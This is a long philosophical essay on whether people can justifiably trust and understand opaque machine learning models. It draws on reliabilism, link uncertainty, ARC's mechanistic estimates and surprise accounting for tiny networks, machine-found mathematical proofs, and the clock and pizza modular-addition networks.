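A process can be reliable in familiar conditions and fail in new ones. Stephan Rasp and colleagues trained a network to replace part of a climate model. It was very accurate in tests but failed when the sea surface warmed by more than 4 degrees, which took temperatures beyond those in its training data. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is less prone to such failures, partly because scientists already had an almost complete library of the basic shapes.

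Durán replies that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, although IBM reportedly exaggerated its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. On Durán's account, the American doctors' beliefs can still be justified, but a hospital elsewhere needs its own evidence that the system is reliable.

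This is a sensible reply, but the hospital then has to know in which cases the system is reliable. Stefan Buijsman and Durán acknowledge in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* that the account does not specify how to combine the indicators or how to find those cases, and they leave this to work on particular applications. Knowing which patterns a network uses would often help, because people could then look for situations in which those patterns no longer hold.

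Humphreys raised a different problem late in his career. He argued that a single error can be serious enough for people to stop regarding a program as reliable, even if it hardly changes the program's success rate. For example, a face-recognition program that almost always identifies the right suspect might once place an innocent person at the scene of a crime.

Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, argues that such errors occur when an indicator of reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing, and looks for conditions under which people should suspend, revise or override their judgement of an algorithm. In 1996, for example, the Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software came from the earlier Ariane 4, where it had worked well, but the new rocket's speed produced a number too large for the space the program had reserved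 for it. A formal check of the software would have found the problem.

That reply works best for programs that people can read. Investigators traced the Ariane fault, for example, to a single number conversion. But when a deep network fails, the computer scientist Judea Pearl said, "you don't have a clue about what went wrong". Its users could conclude that some indicator was inadequate but might not know which one to improve.

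### Who vouches for the process, and what people are owed

The tests that show a model to be reliable may themselves be unreliable. Goldman's theory requires a process to be reliable, but it doesn't require anyone to show that it is. Durán and Formanek find this too permissive for science. They let a scientist rely on a simulation without surveying it, but a scientist who appeals to a test of the simulation must have reasons to trust that test. For example, a run of Schelling's segregation model is worthless if the program that is supposed to place the pieces at random doesn't place them randomly. Someone may then ask for reasons to trust those reasons, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends.

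Durán's later work gives much of this responsibility to communities of researchers, who can notice each other's mistakes. Durán accepts that these communities will sometimes fail and that any judgement of reliability is provisional. The endless chain is a problem for hand calculation too, since the person checking it relies on their own memory and arithmetic. A more practical worry is that outsiders may be unable to run the tests. If only the company that sells a diagnostic program has the data to test it, a hospital has to rely mostly on the company's claims.

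Patients and citizens may also want more than a reliable answer. Durán discusses a network, studied by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted each patient's risk from pneumonia. It rated people with asthma as low-risk. The prediction fitted the data, but patients' outcomes depended on the care they had received, while doctors tend to assume that such a program compares patients who receive the same care. A doctor who sent asthma patients home because of the low score could put them in danger.

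Durán concludes from this that good technical performance and scientific grounding are not enough, and that users must also examine a system's assumptions. A system may even use a definition of health that some patients reject. For example, a community that regards blood transfusions as harmful may consider a member unhealthy for having had one, regardless of the usual measurements. Durán's third type of indicator gives such communities, and the general public, some part in deciding whether to accept a system.

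Public acceptance of a system does not give an individual the reasons for a decision about them. Computational reliabilism is a theory of when a belief is justified, so it can allow that people are also owed such reasons. Durán notes that American federal courts expect a forensic expert's methods to have a reliable scientific basis and known error rates. This standard helps a defendant challenge face recognition in general, but it may not help them find out whether the program went wrong in their own case.

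### Evidence that links a model to the world

Understanding a phenomenon requires more than justified beliefs about it. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that opacity is not the main obstacle to understanding either. She first argues that many gaps in people's knowledge of a model are harmless. A climate scientist using a program that computes a factorial, such as 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, does not need to know which of several methods it uses. Similarly, people can see from Schelling's model how mild preferences can produce segregation without knowing its programming language or which piece moved when.

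For many years, people lacked evidence that such preferences affect where people actually live. Without it, the model gave only a *how-possibly* explanation, an account of what could cause segregation. If institutional racism had caused all actual segregation, Schelling's model would not have explained any of it. A *how-actually* explanation became possible only when later studies gave limited evidence that preferences play a part. Sullivan uses the term *link uncertainty* for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon people want to understand.

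She then compares three deep networks that she considers about equally opaque. Andre Esteva and colleagues trained one to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs, and reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so link uncertainty is low. According to Sullivan, the network can therefore help doctors understand and explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy, and it may reveal new visual signs to investigate. These benefits are limited to some patients, because the network was trained mostly on pictures of white skin and is unreliable on other skin tones.

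Another network, Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people. Its developers tested its predictions of 78 diseases on 76,214 patients, and it did well even on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. But it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The developers suspected that this was because doctors often test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so how often patients were tested revealed little. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests rather than the causes of disease. It can suggest hypotheses, but researchers need further studies before they can use it to understand why people fall ill.

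Link uncertainty is greatest for a network by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, which classified people as gay or straight from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of each person in a pair, it identified the gay person in 91 per cent of cases for men and 83 per cent for women. Wang and Kosinski took this to support a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with such hormones.

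Sullivan concludes that the three networks provide different amounts of understanding because the evidence linking them to the world differs, not because some are more opaque than others. Still, people could hardly understand anything with a model if they knew only its inputs and outputs. Sullivan argues that the makers of deep networks know more than this, because they know how they trained and tested the networks. They can also use *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a classification.

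### Why understanding the network still matters

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart agree that a model needs a link to the world, but deny that this makes understanding the model unimportant. Comparing three equally opaque networks can show that evidence about the world makes a difference, but it can't rule out that opacity does too.

Räz and Beisbart also reject the comparison with factorials. Anyone who learns the short rule for a factorial knows what the program should output for every number, however it works inside. Nobody has such a rule for a network that recognises handwritten digits. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and people have labelled only a minute fraction of them. Schelling's model is also a poor comparison, because Schelling chose its rules and they are simple enough to reason with, whereas a network's rules come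 from training and its makers don't know them.

A network can succeed by relying on a misleading correlation, as the pneumonia model did with asthma. Researchers often can't rule this out, because there is no complete theory of why deep networks do well on new examples. A scientist who used the pneumonia model to explain the disease might conclude that asthma protects people from it.

Sullivan could reply that this is just link uncertainty, since the problem is whether the network's patterns match real causes. But people can't check that without knowing which patterns the network uses. Räz and Beisbart therefore argue that link uncertainty is not independent of ignorance about the network. Sullivan's own example supports them, because a discovery about the dating-photo network, that it used grooming, weakened its link to the hormone theory.

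Räz and Beisbart accept that opaque networks can help people understand a subject in a weaker sense, by revealing correlations and suggesting hypotheses. So they disagree with Sullivan mainly about whether people who know so little about a network can use it to understand why something actually happens.

### Predicting a storm without explaining it

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart examines that question in more detail. Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained 32 networks to forecast the weather, using almost no scientific knowledge of the weather. The forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. Suppose that a scientist knows how to train and run such a network but little else about it, and that the network correctly predicts a thunderstorm. Beisbart asks whether the scientist now understands why the storm occurred.

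Beisbart combines conditions from several theories of understanding and adds a requirement of justification, which such theories rarely mention. On this account, the scientist would need to

- have an explanation of the storm, which might describe a law, a cause or a mechanism
- have one that is largely correct
- accept it
- be justified in accepting it
- be able to reason with it, for example about what would have happened in slightly different conditions

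The network does provide a kind of argument. Its premises are that today's temperatures, pressures and so on have certain values, and that tomorrow's values depend on today's in the way the network calculates. It follows that tomorrow's values will be those of a storm. But the second premise is not a known law of nature, and it does not explicitly describe any causes. The network's millions of weights may contain an explanation, but the scientist cannot tell whether they do, and so has no explanation to accept or reason with.

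A conventional weather simulation may be just as hard to survey, but its programmers built it on the equations of fluid motion, so they know that it contains explanatory laws. Beisbart concludes that the crucial problem is that scientists can't describe the network's workings in terms of weather, such as fronts and rising air, rather than opacity in Humphreys's sense.

Researchers can sometimes find such a description. Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets and extracted Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had designed the network to represent forces between pairs of bodies and built in two of Newton's laws of motion. Beisbart describes this as "explanation in, explanation out". The result is impressive, but it does not show that an ordinary network gives its users an explanation they didn't already partly have.

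Running a model many times with different inputs can reveal more than a single prediction does. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger discuss a machine learning model that reproduced the observed warming of the earth only when its inputs included the effects of human greenhouse gas emissions. This suggests that emissions partly caused the warming, and researchers could draw this conclusion without studying the model's inner workings. The method can mislead if an input varies together with a cause that the model leaves out, so researchers need to know a good deal about the possible causes beforehand.

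Beisbart and Sullivan largely agree here, since both think that scientists can learn something about causes from an opaque model. But Beisbart's argument also shows that reducing link uncertainty is not always enough. With excellent evidence that the skin-cancer network detects melanoma, a doctor can explain why a mole needs a biopsy, but still can't use the network to explain why the mole became cancerous.

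### When mistakes cost more

Sullivan later gave transparency a larger role. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* starts from the idea that people should demand more evidence for a claim when wrongly accepting it would do more harm. Philosophers call the risk of such mistakes *inductive risk*.

Researchers therefore need stronger evidence linking a model to the world when the stakes are high. Sullivan discusses a study of racial bias in American police stops that relied on the officers' perception of each driver's race. The researchers suggested that having other people judge drivers' race from licence photographs might reduce errors. If poor data led people to conclude wrongly that there was no bias, they might not make needed reforms. The standard should be higher still for the dating-photo network, because people have used theories about faces and character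 to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people face discrimination around the world.

Before researchers can test whether a network's patterns hold in the world, they have to extract those patterns, and the extraction methods can mislead. Sullivan argues that higher stakes call for more certainty that an extracted pattern is the one the network uses. Researchers should be willing to use a more reliable method even if it takes far more computing power. A network that reads handwritten numbers needs much less scrutiny than one said to detect sexual orientation. In the latter case, saliency maps showed that the network relied heavily on make-up and hairstyles rather than the shape of the face.

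This brings Sullivan closer to Räz and Beisbart, because it makes some knowledge of how the network works necessary for understanding the world with it. It is less clear that the stakes affect understanding itself. If two researchers know the same things about a network, one doesn't understand less because her mistakes would hurt more people. Sullivan's argument is more convincing as an account of when researchers should *accept* that a model explains something.

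Sullivan also separates this from the decision to use a model in practice, and allows that high stakes might sometimes reduce the need for transparency in that decision. A doctor with a critically ill patient may reasonably follow an opaque program that has proved more reliable than any alternative, but a researcher citing the same program as evidence of what causes the illness would still have to find out what its outputs depend on.

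## Does being able to calculate the output amount to understanding it?

Most large computations are too long for anyone to follow. If length were the only obstacle to understanding them, a person who worked through every step would fully understand why the computation produced its output. Beisbart tests this idea with a thought experiment about a person without the usual limits. Research on very small neural networks, whose outputs an ordinary person could calculate by hand, now also offers a practical test.

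### Susan has checked everything

Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows all the relevant details of the huge number of calculations in a simulation and has checked every one. The simulation is surveyable for Susan, but Beisbart argues that it may still not be fully transparent to her, because she may lack two things.

A person can calculate a system's output without grasping how the steps connect. Suppose that a variable *v* is above 1 at one step because, at the step before, *v* was above 0.8 and two other variables were each above 0.1. The person could know all these facts without knowing that the earlier ones are the reason for the later one.

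Susan could hardly check the step without knowing which numbers went into it, but she may still not understand how the result depends on them. Suppose the program adds the three variables, and in this run it added 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 to get 1.4. Susan can check this sum without noticing what it has in common with similar sums: any three numbers above 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 respectively add up to more than 1, so the exact values didn't matter for the total to exceed 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can know things in isolation, for example that it is raining, without knowing why it is raining or what rain consists of, while the things they understand seem "more structured and interconnected".

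Susan may also be unable to say what would have happened if, for example, one calculation had gone wrong in a particular way. The details of the actual run don't include the answer. In that case, she would fail the two most demanding of Hills's tests, which concern similar cases.

One reply is that Susan could calculate the changed case too, since someone who can check a trillion sums can presumably do another trillion. Beisbart accepts that one can answer such questions by calculating, or by knowing a model well enough to anticipate the results. Beisbart's point that climate models take a long time to rerun doesn't apply to Susan.

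The reply therefore partly succeeds. Susan can work out the effect of any change that someone describes. It is harder for her to reason backwards, for example to find a change that would reduce the simulated rise in sea level from 0.44 to 0.32 metres. Calculation goes from causes to results, so she would have to try one change after another. If the model had 50 parameters with ten possible settings each, there would be 10⁵⁰ combinations to try. If Susan had no limits, she could try them all, and no question would distinguish her from someone who understood the simulation. The thought experiment works better as an argument about people, who can't do a new calculation for every question and so need some other way to answer.

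### Whether Susan lacks a shorter account

*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) offers a theory of what that other way might be. On this view, people understand something when they have compressed information about it into a form useful to their minds, which Wilkenfeld calls a "representational kernel". They must also be able to use the kernel to generate whatever information they need.

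A train timetable is a simple example. One traveller has memorised the 13 departure times between seven and eleven o'clock, while another knows that a train leaves every 20 minutes. Both can say whether there is a train at 9.40, but the second has less to remember and can easily work out what would happen if the trains started half an hour later. Susan is like the first traveller with a far longer list, and checking more steps would only add to that list.

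This is a plausible account of what Susan lacks, but a short description is not enough for understanding, as John Conway's Game of Life shows. The game uses a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. A row of three squares turns into a column of three and back again for ever. Adding two particular squares to the column produces a pattern called the R-pentomino, which changes for 1,103 steps before it settles into pieces that stand still, blink or travel steadily across the grid.

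A person could work through all 1,103 steps on squared paper and still have no idea why it took so many. Beisbart uses the game as a counterexample to a later definition of opacity by Alvarado and Humphreys, on which a representation is opaque if people cannot scrutinise and understand its states or the rules that lead from one state to the next. The game's states and rules are so simple that it would not count as opaque by this definition, but Beisbart thinks that simulations of it are opaque.

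The rules and the five starting squares are also a very short description of everything that follows. If compression meant only brevity, anyone who had learned the rules would understand the R-pentomino.

The same difficulty comes up at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical ways to explain neural networks and predict their behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of ARC's researchers, discusses AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without any training examples. In principle, a short program and a random starting number contain all the information about AlphaZero, because they are enough to repeat its training, but doing so would take an enormous amount of computing. The researcher suggests that a good description might instead be a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run.

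Wilkenfeld's requirement that the compressed information be useful deals with this problem. A person needs an account that is both short and quick to use. Some patterns in the Game of Life have such an account. For example, a five-square pattern called a glider reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows this can say at once that after 400 steps it will be 100 squares further along the diagonal, as long as nothing gets in its way. But people have built patterns in the game that work as general-purpose computers, so no quick method can work for every pattern.

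*Compressing Graphs* develops the theory by combining compression with the idea that people understand things as connected wholes. It proposes that the content of understanding has the form of a graph, a set of points joined by links, which a person can compress. This fits Susan's case well, since she may lack both the links and the short version. The proposal leaves open whether a short version always exists. A list of random digits has none, and there may be nothing to understand about why the fortieth digit is a 7. The same could be true of parts of a neural network.

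### A network that anyone can run by hand

In January 2026 ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as test cases for understanding networks completely. One family of these networks finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. Networks in this family read the numbers one at a time and keep a *hidden state*, a few values that serve as their memory.

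When a list has only two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC built a network by hand that always finds it, using two units, or neurons. Call their values *a* and *b*, both of which start at zero. When the network reads a number *x*, it replaces them as follows, where *f* again turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged:

new *a* = *f*(*x* − *a* + *b*)

new *b* = *f*(*a* − *b* − *x*)

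After both numbers, it produces two outputs, *a* − *b* and *b* − *a*. If the first output is larger, the network has picked the first number as the smaller one, and if the second is larger, it has picked the second. With the inputs 3 and 1, the calculation goes like this:

| Stage | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read 3 | *f*(3 − 0 + 0) and *f*(0 − 0 − 3) | Hidden state (3, 0) |
| Read 1 | *f*(1 − 3 + 0) and *f*(3 − 0 − 1) | Hidden state (0, 2) |
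| Outputs | 0 − 2 and 2 − 0 | −2 and 2 |

The second output is larger, so the network correctly picks the second number, 1. A person could work through a hundred more pairs in an afternoon and find that the network picks correctly every time. They would have good evidence that the network works, but they might not know why.

The reason is short. For any number *z*, *f*(*z*) − *f*(−*z*) = *z*, because at least one of the two terms is zero. After the network reads the first number, *x*₀, the difference *a* − *b* is therefore *x*₀ itself. When it reads the second number, *x*₁, the new values are *f*(*x*₁ − *x*₀) and *f*(*x*₀ − *x*₁). By the same rule, the outputs are

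*x*₁ − *x*₀ and *x*₀ − *x*₁

The outputs are the difference of the inputs and its negative, so the first output is larger exactly when the first number is smaller.

This one line covers every pair of numbers, including pairs nobody has tried. It also lets a person reason backwards. If the outputs are −5 and 5, the first number must have been 5 more than the second. Someone who knows how the line was derived can also see that without *f*, the network would subtract the first number twice and, given the inputs 3 and 5, wrongly pick 5 as the smaller.

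A person who can only calculate the network's output has the same weights as a person who knows why the network produces it. To learn why, the first person needs only a few lines of algebra that bring together what the weights do, and no further facts about the network. This supports Wilkenfeld's view that understanding depends on how people organise their information.

### Networks of 10, 32 and 432 parameters

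ARC also trained a network of the same size on this task. It has ten parameters, and its weights are less tidy than the hand-built ones, so it gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. To explain this, ARC divided all possible pairs of inputs into six regions. In each region, the second output minus the first equals

*a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁

where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive numbers that depend on the region. In four regions the network gets every pair right, because the two inputs are never equal there and the larger of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is the one it should be. The other two regions contain the pairs with equal inputs. There *a*₀ and *a*₁ have to be almost the same, and they match to within about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only when the inputs are nearly equal. From the size of the mismatch, ARC worked out an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured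 rate.

This explanation comes close to checking every case, since ARC went through the regions one by one. ARC still considers it a full understanding because there were so few regions. In networks that calculate in more stages, the number of regions grows exponentially, and checking them all would no longer count as an explanation.

The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC found approximate symmetries in its weights, which let it analyse several regions together. The researchers think they more or less understand this network, although they are less sure. They used what they learned to build a version by hand that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

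The third network has 432 parameters and 16 neurons. Given ten numbers, it finds the second-largest 95.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Calculating its answer for one list takes about 2,600 multiplications. A person who did one every ten seconds would need a little over seven hours, plus some time for the additions. This is tedious, but far less work than the trillions of steps in a climate simulation.

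ARC worked out what five of the neurons approximately do. The first holds the largest number so far, excluding the newest, and the second holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it. After the network reads 5, 2 and 7, for example, the first holds about 5 and the second about 2. The third holds the amount by which the newest number falls short of the largest. The other two help to show what the largest number would be without one particular entry in the list, which is useful because removing the largest number leaves the second-largest at the top.

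ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have many strong connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built one. The descriptions of the five neurons are also only approximate, and ARC did not work out how much the errors matter. The researchers therefore know a good way to do the task and part of how the trained network does it, but they cannot derive its 95.3 per cent accuracy from its weights.

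This is better evidence than Susan's case because it concerns real people and a calculation they can finish. Calculating one output isn't meant to explain the network's accuracy on all lists, which is a good reason not to equate calculation with understanding. People who want to understand a model usually want to know how it treats many cases. Even for a single list, doing 2,600 multiplications may not show anyone what about the list led the network to choose the fourth number rather than the seventh.

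### Explaining accuracy without testing the network

ARC's researchers use a definite standard when they say they failed to understand the third network. They regard an explanation of a network's success as a *mechanistic estimate*, which is an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights. The usual alternative is *sampling*, which means running the network on many random inputs and counting how often it is right.

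*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton et al., 2024) illustrates this kind of reasoning with the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. The sum is 78, but before doing any calculation, a person can reasonably expect the 20 digits to average 4.5, for a total of 90. If they then learn that the first digit is 5, their estimate should rise to 90.5. Someone who took the 5 as a sample of the other digits would instead guess 100.

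A mechanistic estimate never relies on the assumption that unexamined cases resemble the examined ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 for each of a hundred random inputs. Sampling suggests that it nearly always outputs 1. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) argues that this only gives people grounds to think the pattern has a reason, without showing what the reason is. A mechanistic estimate would take account of the hundred known outputs, but would extend the pattern to other inputs only if the network's structure gave a reason to.

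ARC then compares the accuracy of the two methods for the same amount of computing. For the network with ten parameters, a handful of operations gave a more precise answer than thousands of samples would have. For the network with 32 parameters, the two methods were roughly equal. ARC would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to match sampling for the network with 432 parameters, and has challenged other researchers to do it.

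A network's size is less of an obstacle to understanding it than the way training arranges its weights. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described a method for estimating the average output of simple layered networks with random weights. On networks with more than 300,000 weights, it was sometimes as accurate as sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. The method works because the effects of random weights follow fairly simple statistical patterns. Training can arrange weights in ways that break these patterns, and ARC has not yet extended the method to trained networks. So in this respect, researchers can account for a random network better than for a trained one hundreds of times smaller.

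Nobody appears to have published a full explanation of the 432-parameter network since January. Readers who took up the challenge have described more of its neurons and found a repeating cycle in their activity that seems to track positions in the list. Much of this comes from watching the network run, so it does not yet explain the network's accuracy in ARC's sense. ARC also announced a contest in 2026 with at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates, but it concerns random networks.

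### Counting what remains surprising

ARC has another test, which measures how much an explanation leaves unexplained. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduced it in 2024 with this formula:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Surprise is measured in bits, and a fact that could equally well have gone either of two ways counts as one bit. The first term counts the surprise in the explanation itself, which comes from facts that could have been otherwise. The second counts the surprise that remains once a person has the explanation.

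ARC's example is a small circuit with eight inputs, each of them true or false. It looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations. Someone could check every combination and still find the result baffling. ARC counts 256 bits of surprise, one for each combination. If this person notices that the last part of the circuit outputs "true" when either of its two inputs is true, the total falls to about 107 bits, because two random inputs would make it output "true" three times out of four. If they then notice that one half of the circuit always gives the opposite answer to the other half, the total falls to 23 bits. The output is no longer surprising, because one of two opposite answers must be true.

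The circuit makes the difference between calculating and understanding especially clear. Someone who has checked all 256 combinations has no outputs left to calculate, so the explanation can only add the reason for those outputs.

For the trained network with ten parameters, the total surprise is about 40 bits. ARC counts 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and the rough sizes of four of them, and another 4 for which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger in four of the regions. The remaining 22 are for the close match between *a*₀ and *a*₁ in the other two regions, at 11 bits each because 2¹¹ is 2,048. ARC calls an explanation a full understanding if its total surprise is no greater than the selection that went into choosing the weights, also measured in bits. It considers 40 bits of selection plausible, since training probably had to produce the close match.

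The measure also works for things that have no short explanation. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, the list itself may be the best explanation of its answers. The list meets ARC's standard if no other explanation has a lower total.

However, the totals depend on which alternatives were possible. Noticing the type of the circuit's last part counts as one bit only if there were two possible types. If the designer could have used any of the 16 possible rules for combining two true-or-false inputs, the same observation would count as four bits. The comparison between 256 and 23 still holds under such changes, but an exact figure like 40 is less reliable. The word "mechanistic" is also imprecise, as the ARC researcher who discussed AlphaZero admits.

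Critics also worry about facts that have no explanation inside a network. A language model may complete "Barack" with "Obama" because of what happened in American politics, which nobody could deduce from the weights. This researcher answers that people may learn facts about the data from samples, as long as they deduce the network's own behaviour. This division is reasonable, but it may be hard to apply to a model that has learned from much of the internet. The problem doesn't arise for ARC's small networks, because their inputs are random numbers.

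A more serious problem for transparency is that people may not be able to understand these explanations. ARC expects that an explanation of a large network could be as big as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human. An algorithm would use it to estimate the network's behaviour. A person given such an explanation would be in Susan's position again, able to check each line without seeing why the whole thing works. ARC accepts this, and says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach. Its standard is also very demanding, because someone who knows what five of the 16 neurons do surely understands the network better than someone who knows only the weights.

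The tests are therefore most useful for exposing explanations that sound good but explain very little. They do not measure whether a person understands. It is too early to say whether they will work for larger networks. According to the same researcher, as of May 2026 ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem about identifying such structure, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

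### Proofs that machines find and check

Mathematicians now face the same question about proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that the models found the proof on 18 October and that a Lean version existed the next day. The theorem also settles two other central conjectures, so the proof's correctness matters a great deal.

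Like Susan with a simulation, Lean's checking program confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, and it can do so before any mathematician has read the proof. Someone who saw only the result would know that the conjecture is true, but not why. The proof of the four-colour theorem raised this issue fifty years ago, but in that case the computer only worked through cases for a proof that people had designed, whereas AI can now find the whole argument.

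A proof by machine can still become transparent to people. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with an AI research system. Roughly, the theorem is that for yes-or-no questions about random inputs, a quantum computer usually cannot manage with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof has a certificate from the proof checker Lean and that human experts have read and understood it. The certificate would be just as good if nobody had read the proof, but the experts also gained an understanding they can use when they try a similar argument on another problem.

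Their experience also suggests that following the steps is often a good way to reach understanding, though it doesn't guarantee it. A proof helps more than a run of a program, because a run consists of particular numbers, while the steps of a proof are usually general statements, like the line showing that the small network's outputs are *x*₁ − *x*₀ and *x*₀ − *x*₁.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. They accept that AI can now solve major problems. Their declaration is about what mathematics is for, so it cannot settle what understanding consists of. But it would make little sense if a correct and fully checked solution always brought understanding, and few people have more experience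 of the difference between solving a problem and understanding it.

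## Does being able to predict a model amount to understanding it?

People can often predict a system they could never calculate. For example, someone who records barometer readings and storms for a year will notice that storms often follow a fall in the reading. They can then forecast storms fairly well without knowing anything about air. Low air pressure lowers the reading and tends to bring bad weather, but the reading itself doesn't cause storms. If a child pushes the needle down, the record-keeper will wrongly forecast a storm.

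A rule linking falling barometer readings to storms, together with today's reading, is a good reason to expect a storm but does not explain it. Philosophers have used this example against Hempel's view that explanations and predictions have the same logical form. Users of a computer model can likewise predict its output without being able to explain it. A loan officer may notice that a program refuses most applicants from one district, without knowing that it does so because it refuses people with large debts, who are common there. The officer will predict well until someone without debts applies from that district.

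In *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, Räz and Beisbart hold that understanding a phenomenon requires both accurate predictions and something close to the actual explanation. They mean phenomena that scientists study with networks, but the requirement also makes sense for understanding the network itself.

Someone who thinks prediction amounts to understanding could reply that the record-keeper and the loan officer get some predictions wrong. The barometer example shows that predicting familiar cases is not enough for understanding, but predicting every case might be. A harder test for this view is a pair of systems that always give the same answers but work differently.

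### Two ways to add on a clock face

A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. This is modular addition, in which the numbers start again after reaching a limit. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to do modular addition with 59 numbers instead of 12. They describe two methods such networks may use, both of which place the numbers around a circle.

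The *clock* method adds angles. The hours on a twelve-hour dial are 30° apart, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, a full turn plus 30°, and 30° is the position of 1.

The *pizza* method uses the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this midpoint is at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. Doubling 15° gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on one line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. The network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint, which amounts to cutting the dial into slices.

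| Pair | Clock method | Pizza method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 3 | 300° + 90° = 390°, or 30°: the answer is 1 | Midpoint at 15°; doubled, 30°: the answer is 1 |
| 5 and 8 | 150° + 240° = 390°, or 30°: the answer is 1 | Midpoint at 195°; doubled, 390°, or 30°: the answer is 1 |
| 3 and 9 | 90° + 270° = 360°: the answer is 12 | Midpoint at the centre: no answer |
| 2 and 8 | 60° + 240° = 300°: the answer is 10 | Midpoint at the centre: no answer |

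The pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial, because their midpoint is at the centre whatever their sum. No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. The network therefore combines several circles with the numbers in different orders, so two numbers far apart on one circle may be close together on another.

The difference also appears in the scores that a network gives to each possible answer *c* before choosing the highest. If *w* is the angle between one number and the next, the scores for *a* + *b* on one circle are

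clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Both scores are highest when *c* is the correct sum. The pizza score is also multiplied by the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found the clock method in networks with ordinary *attention*, a mechanism that lets a transformer vary how much each part of the input counts. The clock method requires multiplying numbers, which attention can do. When Zhong and colleagues held attention constant, the network used the pizza method, which needs only averages and absolute values.

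Both networks got every sum right. The researchers then removed all but one circle from each. The pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it got every sum wrong when the two numbers differed by certain amounts. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference between the numbers. With three circles, the pizza network scored 91.4 per cent and the clock network 100.

Anyone who can add could have predicted all 3,481 answers of either intact network without knowing that it contained circles. Unlike the barometer forecasts, these predictions are right for every possible input. But they come from understanding addition, and they would not help anyone predict what the network would do if a circle were missing.

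### Whether the two networks really differ

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm. They studied neurons in groups instead of one at a time, including groups from the two networks Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, a group's values formed a disc of midpoints, as in the pizza method, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation.

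They also proved that the clock pattern can't arise if neurons respond to the two inputs in a certain simple and symmetrical way. Hundreds of trained networks behaved this way, so they concluded that the clock method is possible but doesn't occur naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion at a more abstract level, describing both types of network, despite their low-level differences, as carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders.

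The newer evidence covers many more networks and casts doubt on the label "clock" for the first stage of the calculation. It does not overturn the earlier finding that removing circles affected the two networks differently. Whether the two networks use "the same algorithm" depends partly on how much detail the description includes.

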